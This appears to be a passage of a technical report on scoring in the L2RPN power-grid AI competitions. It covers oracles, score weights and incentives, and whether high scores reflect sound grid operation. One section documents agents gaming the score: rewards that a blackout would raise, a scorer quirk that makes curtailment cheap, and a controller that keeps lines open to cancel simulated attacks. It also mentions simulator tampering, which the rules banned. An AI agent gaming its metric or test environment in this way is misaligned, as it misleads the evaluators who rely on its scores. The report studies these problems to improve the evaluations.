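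### The 2019 oracle

Marot and colleagues compared the 2019 agents with their oracle, the search that had access to each scenario's whole future, to find out how many of the available points the agents had collected.

The method works because agents in 2019 could not change demand or generation. Apart from automatic trips, the currents at each step depended only on that step's demand, generation and grid layout. The organisers could therefore calculate the points for a layout at any step without knowing how an agent had reached it.

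Once those points are known, the best run is the sequence of permitted moves with the highest total. A computer can find it exactly because every move leads forward in time:

best total for layout τ at step t = points of τ at step t + highest best total at step t − 1 among the layouts that can reach τ

An invented example has three layouts (A, B and C) and three steps. The grid starts in A, the standard layout. An agent can move it between A and B or between B and C in one step, but not directly between A and C.

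| Layout | Points at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 16 |

An agent that does nothing collects 37 points. A greedy agent takes the best immediate result at each step, so it stays in A, then moves to B and later to C, and collects 43. The oracle moves to B at the first step, which earns one point less than staying in A, but it reaches C one step earlier and collects 45.

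Marot and colleagues rescaled the results so that the do-nothing agent scored 0 and the oracle 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (agent − do-nothing) / (oracle − do-nothing)

The greedy agent in the example scores 75. The organisers switched off the blackout rule for the do-nothing agent, so the scale starts from the score that agent would get from its flows alone.

An agent could in principle score above 100, because the oracle searched only a tiny part of the 2⁷⁶ possible layouts, but the oracle still beat every agent. The winning entry, Lebron James, scored between 47 and 93 on the ten test scenarios, and Smart Dispatcher scored between -10.5 and 72.5. Smart Dispatcher's negative score means its switching left the grid with less spare capacity than doing nothing would have.

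Smart Dispatcher also had a blackout in one of these scenarios, for which the competition gave it zero points. In the example, zero points would give a rescaled score of -462. Its published scores are all far higher, so they probably leave out the blackout penalty and compare only the flows.

### Fear of a blackout, or lack of foresight

The oracle changed the layout every two or three steps on average, or roughly 290 to 430 times in a three-day scenario. Most agents seldom acted. The agent Lebron James, for example, left the grid alone whenever every line was below 80% of its limit.

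Marot and colleagues attribute this to the fear of a single blackout, and the scoring rule makes that explanation plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that the oracle collects 10% more points than the do-nothing agent. An agent with a rescaled score of 72, about the average for Lebron James, collects 7.2% more than the do-nothing agent, so matching the oracle would raise its total by only 2.6%. If it has a blackout, it loses all its points for that scenario. The extra switching therefore raises its total only if it causes fewer than one additional blackout in about 38 scenarios.

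Smart Dispatcher's results suggest that the ability to plan mattered too. It acted far more often than the other agents, continuously trying to improve its score, but it switched back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded. Marot and colleagues suspect that its own actions caused some of the overloads. On average it scored almost 30 points less than Lebron James, an agent that mostly waited.

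The oracle also had exact information about the future, up to three days ahead, while the agents' forecast covered a single step. Part of the gap between 72 and 100 therefore comes from this extra information, and no change to the score could have removed it. To measure the rest, the organisers would have needed a second oracle that planned as well as the first but used only the forecast.

The points for spare capacity affected the top of the ranking. Three entries, two of them from the team Geirina, finished all ten scenarios, so only these points could separate them. Blackouts affected the other entries' scores far more than spare capacity did.

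### Twenty points that nobody earned

In the second 2020 competition, the last 20 points of each scenario rewarded lower losses. According to Marot and colleagues, no team earned any of these points.

The teams had not trained for them. Baidu's winning agent used only its survival time as a reward. This was sensible, because the score below 80 points depends almost entirely on survival.

Other teams used somewhat more elaborate rewards, mostly similar to those supplied with the simulator. The third-placed team may have summed several criteria into one number. No team used a multi-objective reward, which keeps goals such as safety and cost separate during training, although the simulator offered one.

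The leading agents also followed hand-written rules that left little room for reducing losses. They did nothing when no line was close to its limit, and they returned the grid to its original layout when they could. An agent that follows both rules spends most of the week in the original layout, with ordinary losses. Across the 24 test weeks of the robustness track, Baidu's agent changed a substation 299 times, the second-placed agent 173 times and the third-placed agent 296 times. The highest of these figures is about 12 changes a week, whereas an agent acting at the 2019 oracle's pace would make between 670 and 1,000.

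### Why nobody reduced the losses

Marot and colleagues wondered afterwards how hard the task was and how large the incentive should have been. The physics of the grid suggests that the task was very hard. In the usual approximation for high-voltage grids, power spreads over the lines in the way that makes

Σ x_ℓ · f_ℓ²

as small as possible, where f is the flow on a line and x its reactance, the property that mainly decides how power divides between paths. Losses are roughly proportional to the same sum with the resistance r in place of x. If the ratio of r to x were the same for every line, the standard layout, with every line in service and every substation joined, would already have the lowest possible losses for a given pattern of generation. Opening a line forces its flow to zero, and splitting a substation stops power from passing between its two busbars. Both add a restriction, and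 a minimum under more restrictions cannot be lower.

In practice the ratio of resistance to reactance varies between lines and is usually lower at higher voltages. The IEEE 118 grid has lines at both 138 and 345 kilovolts, so an agent could save some energy by pushing more power onto the 345-kilovolt lines. This probably could not cut losses by the 20% needed for full marks.

The 2019 oracle is not evidence that it could. The oracle maximised spare capacity, which depends on each line's thermal limit and not its resistance, and the organisers had deliberately set tight limits along one corridor.

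Redispatching could not earn the points either. Moving 1 MW of generation between places counts as 2 MW in the bill, so the move would have to reduce losses by more than 2 MW to lower the bill. In the worked week, losses are 2% of demand, and moving a megawatt typically changes them by a few hundredths of a megawatt. An agent that redispatched for safety also quickly used up any savings. Cutting losses by 10% all week saves €16,800, which pays for about four hours of the 40 MW shift in the earlier examples. Four of the five leading teams on the robustness track and three of the five on the adaptability track used redispatching.

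The reference agent runs without overload trips, so it never has to split a substation to protect a line. A real agent has to do this, which usually raises its losses, and it must recover that increase before it can score above 80.

The incentive was small compared with the reward for survival, but it could affect rankings. If a team finished half of its weeks without redispatching and cut losses by 5% in those weeks, its average would rise by 2.5 points, more than the 1.8 points that separated first and third place on the adaptability track. But keeping the grid running for one more day in each of two or three unfinished weeks would have earned about as much, and Baidu's change of training method had added 10 points, so teams with limited time had good reason to work on survival first.

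A badly placed 100 anchor cannot explain the result, because any saving below the reference cost would still have lifted an agent slightly above 80. This holds whether the anchor was at the 20% target, which may have been unrealistic, or at a cost of zero, as in the public code, which makes the points harder to earn.

Difficulty is therefore the best explanation for why nobody earned the points, and the small incentive probably explains why hardly anyone tried. The organisers could test the difficulty on the weeks that the do-nothing agent completes, where no overloads force an agent to act and each 1% saving earns five points instead of one under the published rule. They could search a few of these weeks for the layouts with the lowest losses. If they found savings of only 1% or 2%, they would know that the 100 anchor was out of reach.

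### Several goals in one score

Marot and colleagues suggested framing the evaluation of several goals differently in future. In the 2021 and 2023 editions, the organisers gave new goals their own part of the score, while losses stayed inside operating cost. The 2023 code by RTE (2023) calculates the score of a scenario as

score = 0.6 × operating cost + 0.25 × alerts + 0.15 × renewables

where each part is itself a score with a maximum of 100. The alert part, which the code calls assistant confidence, judges the agent's warnings. Artelys explains that an agent should raise an alert when it expects that it could not cope with a line failure in the next hour. The renewables part falls as the agent curtails more wind and solar power.

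How much each part can affect the total score depends on its minimum as well as its weight. In RTE's code, the minimum is -100 for the renewables score and -300 for the alert score. The table also converts each part into operating-cost points and euros, using the example week, in which the do-nothing agent's grid collapses halfway through and each operating-cost point below 80 is worth about €104,000.

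| Part | Range | Weight in 2023 | Largest possible change in the total | One point equals, in operating points | In the worked week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | -100 to 100 | 0.6 | 120 | 1 | €104,000 |
| Alerts | -300 to 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.42 | €43,000 |
| Renewables | -100 to 100 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.25 | €26,000 |

Because the alert score can fall to -300, it can change the total almost as much as operating cost. Going from the best to the worst alert score lowers the total by 100 points, while an immediate blackout in a week that the agent would otherwise have finished at 80 lowers it by 108 through operating cost. The renewables part can never change the total that much.

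Gaining one renewables point is worth up to €26,000 of redispatching, enough for six and a half hours of the 40 MW shift. But a renewables point is worth only about 12 minutes of keeping the grid running, so an agent should still curtail if that is the only way to prevent a blackout.

An agent can often protect its renewables score without raising its operating cost, because a curtailed megawatt-hour costs the same as a redispatched one. If a wind farm and a gas plant both feed an overloaded line, turning down either by 40 MW costs the same, but only curtailing the wind farm lowers the renewables score. The two goals conflict when there is only wind or solar power behind the bottleneck, or when the other plants cannot reduce their output fast enough.

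### Would other weights have changed the 2023 winner?

Artelys, which won the 2023 edition, published the component scores of the three leading entries. RTE's default weights reproduce the published totals to within rounding, which confirms that the organisers used them. The last two columns show the totals recalculated with other weights.

| Entry | Operating cost | Renewables | Alerts | Total in 2023 | With 0.8 for operating cost and 0.2 for renewables | With equal weights |
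|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 66.24 | 69.25 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.16 | 69.67 |
| Third place | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.58 | 65.38 |

The ranking depends on the weights. Artelys won because its 12-point lead on alerts added 3.0 points to its total. The second-placed agent gained less from its own leads, 1.95 points on renewables and 0.25 on operating cost. If the ratio between the weights for operating cost and renewables stays the same, Artelys wins only when alerts count for more than about 19% of the total. With equal weights for all three, it loses by 0.4 points.

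The three leading agents also differed more on the newer goals than on operating cost. After weighting, the gap between the best and worst of them was 1.5 points on operating cost, 1.95 on renewables and 3.6 on alerts. The agents had become similarly good at keeping the grid running, so the smaller parts of the score determined their ranking.

This recalculation assumes the teams would have submitted the same agents under other weights. They probably would not have, since Artelys says it developed its agent under severe time pressure and could have spent the time elsewhere. Artelys' winning margin of 0.85 points could also be luck, since even the lowest threshold in the previous section was 2.6 points.

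Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reproduce the score of 66.24 that Artelys reports for its agent when alerts do not count, as in the second track of the 2023 edition. Krame Kadurha and colleagues give the same weights for 2026. An operating point is worth four renewables points in both years, so the organisers kept the balance between the two goals and removed only the alerts.

The second track also rewarded how well an agent adapts to an unfamiliar simulator, which no other part of the score measured. The organisers compared each agent's performance before and after retraining. Artelys' agent fell from 66.24 to 61.74 on the new simulator and recovered to 63.29 after retraining. This comparison favours agents that perform poorly on the new simulator before retraining. An agent that fell to 45 and recovered to 55 would show a much larger improvement, although it would still run the grid worse than Artelys'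 agent did before retraining.

### What agents now optimise

The teams built the newer goals into their agents. When switching is not enough, Artelys' agent solves an optimisation problem that reduces the flow on congested lines while minimising cost and carbon emissions, and it favours redispatching over curtailment. Despite this preference, the agent's renewables score was the lowest of the three.

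The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026 similarly favors redispatch over curtailment. Its dispatch calculation assigns a penalty of 48 units to moving one generator by 40 MW and 2,000 to curtailing 40 MW of wind or solar power. In quiet periods, the controller lifts curtailment before reversing redispatch.

Avoiding overloads still takes priority when the controller compares candidate actions. A single line at 102% of its limit adds at least 0.08 to an action's penalty, while curtailing every wind and solar plant on the grid adds only 0.05. Redispatching adds nothing to the penalty while any line is at or above 90% of its limit.

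The comparison has no term for energy losses, although under the published rule cutting them by 10% would add 8 points to the 2026 score of a week finished without paid corrections. The controller does reward spare capacity on the lines, but its formula works against reducing losses. Each line below its limit gets (1 − ρ)² points, where ρ is the line's loading, whereas the 2019 competition gave 1 − ρ². Under the controller's formula, two lines at 60% of their limits get 0.32 points in total, while two lines at 100% and 20% get 0.64. If the lines are identical, the uneven flows lose 44% more energy as heat.

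## How agents exploited the scoring and the rules of the test

An agent can raise its score by following sound operating practice, by tailoring its actions to the scoring formula and neglecting whatever earns no points, or by using a simulator rule that has no counterpart on a real grid. Its makers can also raise the score by breaking the competition's rules. All of these except the rule-breaking are well documented.

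### Sound practice that also scores well

Operators study a planned outage before it begins and rearrange the grid if necessary, and the controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026 does the same. In the hour before a line is due to go out of service, it simulates the outage as if it happened immediately. If that would end the scenario or push any line to 130% of its limit, the controller looks for a better layout and adopts it before the outage.

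The team ran the controller with and without this feature on the same 764 scenarios. It completed 706 with the feature and 689 without it. The comparison depends on the scenarios that ended differently, of which 23 succeeded only with the feature and 6 only without it. If the feature made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand trials (p = 0.002).

The controller takes some of its layouts from a record that the team compiled by testing many layouts on the planned outages in past scenarios. The submitted record covers one line and contains 246 layouts of one substation. Operators may also keep instructions for recurring outages, but the gain from this record would not carry over to another grid unless someone compiled a new one.

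The controller also tries to keep generators above their minimum output so that they can still reduce it later. This is sound practice, but it did not clearly improve the results. The controller completed 706 scenarios with this precaution and 697 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

### Waiting until a line is nearly full

The leading teams of 2020 all programmed their agents to do nothing unless a line was close to its limit. This rule is nearly optimal under the competition's scoring because the operating cost includes no charge for heavily loaded lines. A line at 95% of its limit adds only its energy losses to the cost, and so does a line at 105% until the protection trips it.

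In a calm hour, an agent can therefore gain only by reducing losses. Suppose an agent in the example week finds a switching action that cuts losses by 5% for a day. This saves €1,200, which adds 0.7 points to the score if the agent has not paid for any corrections. If the action instead leads to a blackout halfway through the week, the score falls from 80 to 0, so the action is worthwhile only if it causes such a blackout less than once in about 110 attempts. If the agent has already spent money on redispatching, the same saving adds 0.01 points, and the risk has to be below about one in 7,000.

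Waiting also saves computing time, which the organisers limit.

The 2026 controller waits even longer before it runs a full search for topology actions, normally until it forecasts that a line will reach 130% of its limit within ten minutes. Below that level, it adjusts generators and batteries or does nothing. This works because an overloaded line normally does not trip immediately.

A mild overload that persists is dangerous, but over ten minutes it can look the same as a brief peak. The controller therefore checks 40 minutes ahead when the grid is overloaded. Without this check, the controller completed 688 scenarios instead of 706 (p = 0.015).

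Waiting is often prudent for real operators too, because some overloads pass by themselves, switching wears out equipment, and any action can go wrong. An agent that usually waits can still act quickly when it has to. Marot and colleagues found that, for each of the three leading agents on the robustness track, more than 70% of action sequences consisted of a single substation change. But Baidu's agent made 20 changes in four hours one December morning after an attack on a major line.

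The rule becomes imprudent when a grid that looks calm could not survive the loss of a line. Suppose n identical parallel lines each have a loading of ρ. If one trips, the loading of the others rises to

ρ × n / (n − 1)

If one of n identical parallel lines fails, the others stay within their limits only if each line's loading ρ was at most (n − 1)/n, which is 67% for three lines, 80% for five and 90% for ten. An agent that waits until a line reaches 90% is safe against a single failure only where the lost flow spreads over many other lines. Operators routinely check for such failures, but an agent that relies only on a loading threshold does not.

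How many points agents lose through this neglect depends on how often lines fail. They lost few on the 2020 adaptability track, which had no opponent, but on the robustness track, where lines failed every day, the neglect could cause blackouts. The 2026 controller does part of a proper check. When the grid is fairly heavily loaded, it simulates the loss of the most loaded line that the opponent can attack. If that would push another line above 170% of its limit, the controller tries to adjust generators, renewable plants and batteries in advance.

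### When the training reward rises and the score does not

Entrants design their own training rewards, so an agent can learn to maximise a reward that is only weakly related to the competition score. Suppose a team sets the reward to minus the cost of losses. An agent that finishes the example week earns -168,000. An agent that causes a blackout at the first step has no further losses, so it earns a higher reward, close to 0. During training, the reward could rise from -168,000 towards 0 while the competition score falls from 80 to -100.

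Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues designed their reward to avoid this trap. They wanted it to be mostly positive, because an agent that is penalised at every step may learn to crash the grid early. Their formula for a legal action is

reward = (maximum loss − loss) / maximum loss

where the loss is generation minus demand, multiplied by the marginal price, and the maximum loss is the whole generation multiplied by the same price. The price cancels out, which leaves

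reward = demand / generation

In the worked week this is 1,000/1,020, or 0.980 per step. Cutting losses by 10% raises it to 0.982. Surviving one more step therefore adds as much as cutting losses by 10% for about 500 steps. The formula works almost like Baidu's survival-time reward, although it is written in terms of losses.

It can still diverge from the competition score because it counts a step at night as much as one at the evening peak, although an hour without supply costs more at the peak.

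Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues therefore checked their agents against the competition's metric as well. They call the problem "reward farming", in which an agent concentrates on its reward and does poorly on other things that matter. Their agents did well on both measures, so the study demonstrates a useful check but gives no example of reward farming. The check was fairly easy to pass, because on their grid the reward and the score both depend on survival and losses. They also misstated the scale of the score, but that does not affect the finding that the agents had lower costs than the do-nothing agent.

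The same experiments show that a lower training reward can come with a better agent. Adding an opponent during training lowered rewards because it made the grid harder to run, but the agents became reliable sooner. The team measured reliability by counting the training steps an agent needed before it completed a scenario in every later evaluation, all run without an opponent. On one of the two scenarios kept out of training, agents that received the grid as a network of its individual elements needed an average of 1.45 million steps when trained without an opponent and 0.11 million when trained with one. The average without an opponent covers only five runs, and its wide spread suggests that one run never became reliable and the other four did so early.

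Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that one earlier version of their agent, which used a learned program to choose actions directly, performed worse after training than before. They do not say what happened to its training reward. They also trained programs to predict which of several actions would lead the grid to survive a later outage. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, these programs ranked them correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

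### An automatic search for rewards

A team can avoid a misleading reward by using the competition score to choose among rewards. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, automate this with a language model that writes reward functions as code. For each candidate reward, a program trains an agent on the 14-substation practice grid and calculates the agent's competition score. The language model then uses the scores, learning curves and any error messages from earlier attempts to write new candidates. Its instructions are to avoid rewards that rise while the score does not.

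After 128 candidates, the method's best score was about 2.9 times the average of five other automatic search methods. Its best agent also finished the most four-week scenarios. One competing method finished a few, and the others finished none.

Li and colleagues describe the 16 scenarios behind these scores as held out. The agents did not train on them, but the search program averaged each candidate's score over them, kept the candidate if it beat the best so far, and returned the highest-scoring one at the end. The language model also saw the scores and used them to decide what to try next. In the competitions' terms, these were validation scenarios, and the team reports no separate test set for the power grid.

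The best result is therefore probably too high. The calculation that gave an excess of 6 points for 42 equally good variants tested on 24 weeks gives about 9 points for 128 candidates tested on 16 scenarios. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the candidates were not equally good and the grid was different.

Luck in training may also have inflated the scores. Each agent trained for only 10,240 steps, about five weeks of simulated time, and every search used the same random seed. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores, because each method had the same number of attempts on the same 16 scenarios. The team could find out whether the scores are inflated by running the agents trained with the winning rewards on new scenarios.

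A search that maximises the score directly may also find quirks in the scoring. Li and colleagues describe one that would make curtailment cheaper than it appears. They report that the official scorer charges for the change in curtailed power from one step to the next, not for the full amount at every step, and refunds the charge when the agent lifts the curtailment.

If they are right, curtailing 40 MW of wind for a day in the worked week costs €167 at the start, which the agent gets back at the end if the price has not changed. The other generators must produce 40 MW more, which counts as redispatch and costs €48,000. Turning down a gas plant by 40 MW and raising other generators by the same amount costs €96,000. An agent minimising only operating cost should therefore curtail first, the opposite of what an operator trying to use renewable power would want. The separate score for renewable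 power in the 2023 and 2026 editions works against this. The 2026 controller penalises curtailment much more heavily than redispatching, so it does not appear to exploit the lower cost of curtailment.

### Keeping lines open to cancel attacks

The clearest use of a simulator rule comes from the 2026 edition. In that edition, the opponent can attack 22 of the grid's 186 lines, with 6 in one region, 10 in another and 6 in the third. Each region has its own hidden schedule, with attacks scheduled about 32 hours apart, or roughly five times a week, and lasting two hours on average. The opponent picks its target at random, but is more likely to pick heavily loaded lines. In a region with six attackable lines, it picks the most loaded one 30% of the time and the least loaded one 7.5% of the time.

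When an attack is due, the simulator checks whether all of the region's attackable lines are in service and cancels the attack if any are out.

The countdown does not restart after a cancelled attack, so the simulator takes the next attack from the schedule at the following step and cancels that too, until none are left. With about five attacks a week, one open line can therefore clear a region's whole schedule within about 25 minutes of the first attack falling due.

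Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller disconnects one chosen line in each region when no line is loaded above 95% of its limit. While no line is overloaded, it also does not reconnect an attackable line if that is the only one disconnected in its region.

The team chose the three lines in advance by simulating the loss of each candidate and picking those that left the rest of the grid least loaded. They excluded lines whose removal would split the grid or leave another attackable line as the only link between two parts of it. The controller opens a line without first simulating the effect, so it may do so at an unsafe moment.

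| Agent | Scenarios completed, out of 764 | Attacks carried out | Attacks per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 | 0.08 |
| Same controller, without opening the chosen lines | 679 | 2,378 | 3.1 |
| Do-nothing agent | 152 | 1,226 | 1.6 |
| Reconnection-only agent | 92 | 3,513 | 4.6 |

Opening the lines prevented 97% of the attacks and reduced the number of failed scenarios from 85 to 58. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The controller completed 60 scenarios only when it opened the lines and 33 only when it did not, which suggests that running the grid with three lines open can itself cause failures.

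The comparison probably understates the value of the cancellation rule, because the version that did not open lines still left some lines disconnected after an attack, which protected those regions from further attacks. That version was attacked about three times per scenario, or once per region, as one would expect if the first attack in each region usually prevented the rest.

The team does not report the effect on the score. If a finished week is worth 50 to 80 points more than a failed one, 27 more finished weeks out of 764 would raise the average by 2 to 3 points, before counting any extra losses from the open lines. The controller completed 89% of the scenarios without opening any lines, so most of its success does not depend on the rule.

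### Why doing nothing beat reconnecting lines

The cancellation rule also put agents that reconnected lines at a disadvantage, although reconnecting is normally sensible. A line that the opponent has disconnected stays out until the agent reconnects it, and the opponent can't attack that region again in the meantime. The do-nothing agent never reconnects lines, so it suffers at most one attack per region each week. The reconnection-only agent opens the region to attack again whenever it reconnects the line. It faced almost three times as many attacks and completed 92 scenarios, against 152 for the do-nothing agent.

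In 2020 the leading teams also had their agents reconnect lines as soon as the rules allowed. On that year's robustness track, this alone was enough to beat the do-nothing agent. On CodaLab, the organisers describe that track's opponent as attacking daily and do not mention a cancellation rule. The 2020 result compares scores and the 2026 result compares completed scenarios, so they are not directly comparable, but they point in opposite directions.

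The rule also affects the scale of the 2026 score. A score of 0 corresponds to the do-nothing agent, whose grid survives longer because the rule protects it. An agent that reconnects lines promptly, as an operator would, is therefore compared with one that faces fewer attacks.

### What a freer attacker would do

On a real grid, a storm can still hit a region where one line is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy.

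Opening a line as a precaution can turn a harmless failure into an emergency. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 60 MW each. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and stay within their limits. If the controller has already opened one line, the other two carry 90 MW each from the start, which is still below the controller's 95% threshold. If one of these then fails, the last line carries 180 MW and trips after about 15 minutes unless the agent relieves it. The team chose lines that have little effect on the rest of the grid, which should make such cases less common.

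Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested only one grid and one kind of opponent, and suggest further tests with attackers that adapt their timing and targets. The organisers could first make a simpler change by letting the opponent strike any attackable line still in service. Running the same 764 scenarios with that change would show whether keeping lines open helps or harms the controller. Until then, the 62 attacks show how rarely the opponent could strike, but are little evidence of how well the controller copes when it does.

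The team disclosed the rule and measured its effect separately, so readers can discount that effect. If a team did not disclose such a trick, its high score would look like skill in handling outages.

### Breaking the rules of the competition

Opening a line is an ordinary action that the simulator allows, so the 2026 controller did not tamper with the test. In the rules of the second 2020 competition, on CodaLab, the organisers said they would check that submissions did not change the simulated environment in any way, and would consider such a change cheating. They also banned multiple accounts, which a team could have used to get around the limit on submissions. A team had to comply with the rules to appear on the final leaderboard.

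Entrants could change the simulator while training at home, for example by switching off overload trips to make the grid easier to learn on. An entrant who did the same on the competition server could have scored 80 in most weeks just by reconnecting lines, matching the reconnection-only reference agent. That is well above the winning score on either track. The organisers' published accounts do not mention anyone trying this.

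The final leaderboard of the first 2020 competition, held at WCCI, includes only entrants who beat the do-nothing agent and complied with the rules, according to L2RPN's results page. The page does not explain which rules mattered or why the organisers specified compliance. Neither it nor CodaLab's page for the competition shows whether any entry was removed.

No reason for the restriction is on record. The organisers may have removed entries, or they may have applied a general condition like the one they published a few weeks later for the next competition, so the wording alone is not evidence that anyone cheated.

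## Whether a good score means good grid operation

An agent that follows the rules and exploits no quirk of the simulator can still run the grid in a way that no control room operator would accept. Its score depends on operating cost and how long the grid keeps running, but transmission operators also have to meet safety rules and understand their actions well enough to take responsibility for them.

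### What operators need

European operators such as RTE and TenneT work under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017). Its central requirement is the N-1 rule, under which the grid has to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, that element can be a branch, such as a line, or an injection, such as a power station.

The regulation also defines several states of a grid. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would remain so after any fault on the operator's list, given the remedies available to the operator. In the alert state, the grid is within its limits, but at least one listed fault would push it outside them even with those remedies. Operators have to simulate the listed faults at least every 15 minutes to find out which state the grid is in.

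Operators do not always have to keep flows low in advance, because remedies applied after a fault also count. In the earlier example of three parallel lines with limits of 100 MW each, an operator may send more than 200 MW through them if, when one line fails, the other two can tolerate a short overload until a prepared action relieves them. After a fault, the operator has to return the grid to the normal state as soon as possible, so that the damaged grid can also withstand the next fault.

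Operators also prefer to switch as little as possible. The regulation requires them to consider the risk that a topology change causes a failure or a short circuit. According to *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), TenneT wants to minimise the number of busbar operations between layouts. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that staff at the two operators it studied still find layouts by hand, from experience. They would probably hesitate to use a layout they did not understand.

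In some situations, the regulation permits load shedding, which means disconnecting some consumers on purpose, as a remedy. Someone also has to check an agent's proposals in time. In their paper on the 2021 edition, Marot and colleagues expect operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future because the grid has to be so reliable.

| What operators need | Does the score reward it? |
|---|---|
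| The grid can withstand the loss of any one element | Indirectly, in editions with an opponent, and only for the lines it attacks |
| After a fault, the grid is soon ready for the next one | Indirectly, if another attack follows |
| Few switching actions that people can understand | No, although waiting times limit how often an agent can act |
| Limited load shedding instead of a collapse | No, and agents cannot do it |
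| Actions that a person can check in time | No, although the 2021 and 2023 editions rewarded warnings |

### Ready for the next fault

If no fault occurs, an agent that keeps the grid in the alert state for a whole week scores the same as one that keeps it in the normal state at the same cost. The opponent causes faults, so an agent that leaves the grid vulnerable risks a blackout. But the opponent tests only part of the N-1 rule, because it attacks only some lines and never disconnects a power station. In 2026 an agent could also prevent most attacks by keeping one line open in each region.

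The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues prepares for some faults. The team found that losing either of two particular lines was especially dangerous, and stored a tested substation layout for each. The controller can switch to a line's stored layout when that line reaches 92% of its limit and is the most loaded attackable line in its region, and it switches back after the loading falls below 88%. The N-1 rule requires this kind of preparation for every element on an operator's list, whether or not an opponent is likely to attack it.

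Real operators pay in advance to prevent overloads that would appear only if a grid element failed. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), from a project with the four German transmission operators, describes how they include these measures when they plan redispatching a day ahead. An agent in the competition has to weigh the cost of such measures against the chance of an attack.

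Some common agent behavior may also conflict with the rule. The leading teams of 2020 had their agents return the grid to its original layout whenever possible. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms* examined one highly congested day and found that avoiding overloads after every fault it considered required long periods away from that layout. Returning early that day would have left the grid open to an overload after at least one of those faults. Because this finding covers a single day, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

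An agent also needs room to change the generators' output, and line loadings do not measure that room. Krame Kadurha and colleagues looked at how much further all generators together could reduce their output in the next five minutes. The median was 151 MW at the end of completed scenarios, but 79 MW in scenarios that ended because the generators could not carry out the agent's orders.

### How the best agents switched

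Marot and colleagues analysed how the three leading agents on the 2020 robustness track changed substations over the 24 test weeks. The agents came from Baidu, Huawei and State Grid of China, the country's main grid operator.

| Agent | Substation changes | Different substations | Action sequences with a single change | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (1st) | 299 | 18 | more than 70% | 6 |
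| Huawei (2nd) | 173 | 20 | more than 80% | 5 |
| State Grid of China (3rd) | 296 | 16 | more than 70% | 15 |

A sequence here is a run of consecutive changes that ends when the agent does nothing. Huawei's agent usually made one change and stopped. State Grid's agent sometimes made up to 15 in a row, at as many as seven substations. Baidu's agent fell between them, and more than 20% of its sequences had two or three changes.

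Marot and colleagues suggest that operators might prefer Baidu's pattern because it involves a moderate number of substations and medium-length sequences, but they do not report asking any operators. Baidu's agent also made the most changes of the three, so Huawei's agent seems to fit TenneT's wish for few busbar operations better. However, Huawei's agent used the most substations, so staff would have had to be familiar with more layouts.

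The totals are also hard to compare because the agents survived for different lengths of time. State Grid's agent made almost as many changes as Baidu's but scored about 15 points less, which suggests that its runs ended sooner, so it probably made more changes per hour.

None of this affects the score directly, and a modest charge for switching would have little effect on it. Baidu's agent made 126 more changes than Huawei's, or about five a week. In the worked week, one point below 80 corresponds to about €104,000, so the organisers would have to charge about €20,000 per change for this difference to lower Baidu's score by one point. A charge that high could discourage an agent from making a change that prevents a blackout.

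How much switching is worthwhile also depends on the operator. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) gave its planning agent a setting for how strongly to prefer topology changes over redispatching. A stronger preference reduced redispatching and increased the number of switching actions. The study excluded the 118 of its 364 simulated days that had no congestion, and it switched off the attacks. It suggests that the best setting may vary with the day, the grid and the operator, so planners would benefit from several candidate plans. The competition's score applies the same balance for every operator and does not penalize switching.

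### A December morning

Baidu's agent showed both strengths and weaknesses in the December week that Marot and colleagues rated nearly impossible. At 6 a.m. on 11 December, the opponent disconnected a very high voltage line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the grid. The power shifted to smaller lines nearby, overloading some and leaving others with little spare capacity. Demand kept rising until 10 a.m., so new overloads appeared while the agent was still dealing with the old ones.

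Baidu's agent, the only one to survive the attack, made about 20 changes at seven substations over these four hours, some in sequences of three to five. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman, because people find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions.

The opponent attacked again a little later, and the grid collapsed. Marot and colleagues write that a human could most probably have solved this second problem.

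They do not explain why the agent failed. Its switching may have removed the overloads but left the grid in a layout that could not withstand another fault. Under the European rules, an operator in that position would have had to work on restoring the normal state. The organisers could test this by simulating the loss of each line in the grid as it stood at ten o'clock. If most losses caused overloads that no allowed action could relieve, the agent's earlier switching was probably part of the cause. If the grid could withstand nearly all of them, the agent handled the last attack badly.

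The agent earns credit for each extra hour after the difficult attack, and its failure in the easier attack scores the same as any other blackout at that time.

A human operator would also have struggled to supervise the agent that morning. Changes to the grid layout can come five minutes apart, in sequences of three to five. The required analysis of possible faults may run only every 15 minutes, so the layout could change three times between two analyses. An operator could reject the proposals, but would then have to find another solution while the lines were overloaded.

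In 2021 the organisers had agents send the operator an alarm when they had little confidence in their actions. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that caused a blackout received a positive alarm score if it had raised an alarm within a suitable time beforehand and a negative one otherwise. Each alarm used part of a limited attention budget, so an agent could not warn constantly. One leading entry raised an alarm when it could not resolve an overload.

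An alarm signals when the operator should take over, but it does not make the agent's other actions easier to understand. It also depends on the agent detecting its own limits, so an agent that classifies a risky sequence as safe will not raise an alarm.

### Cutting off some consumers

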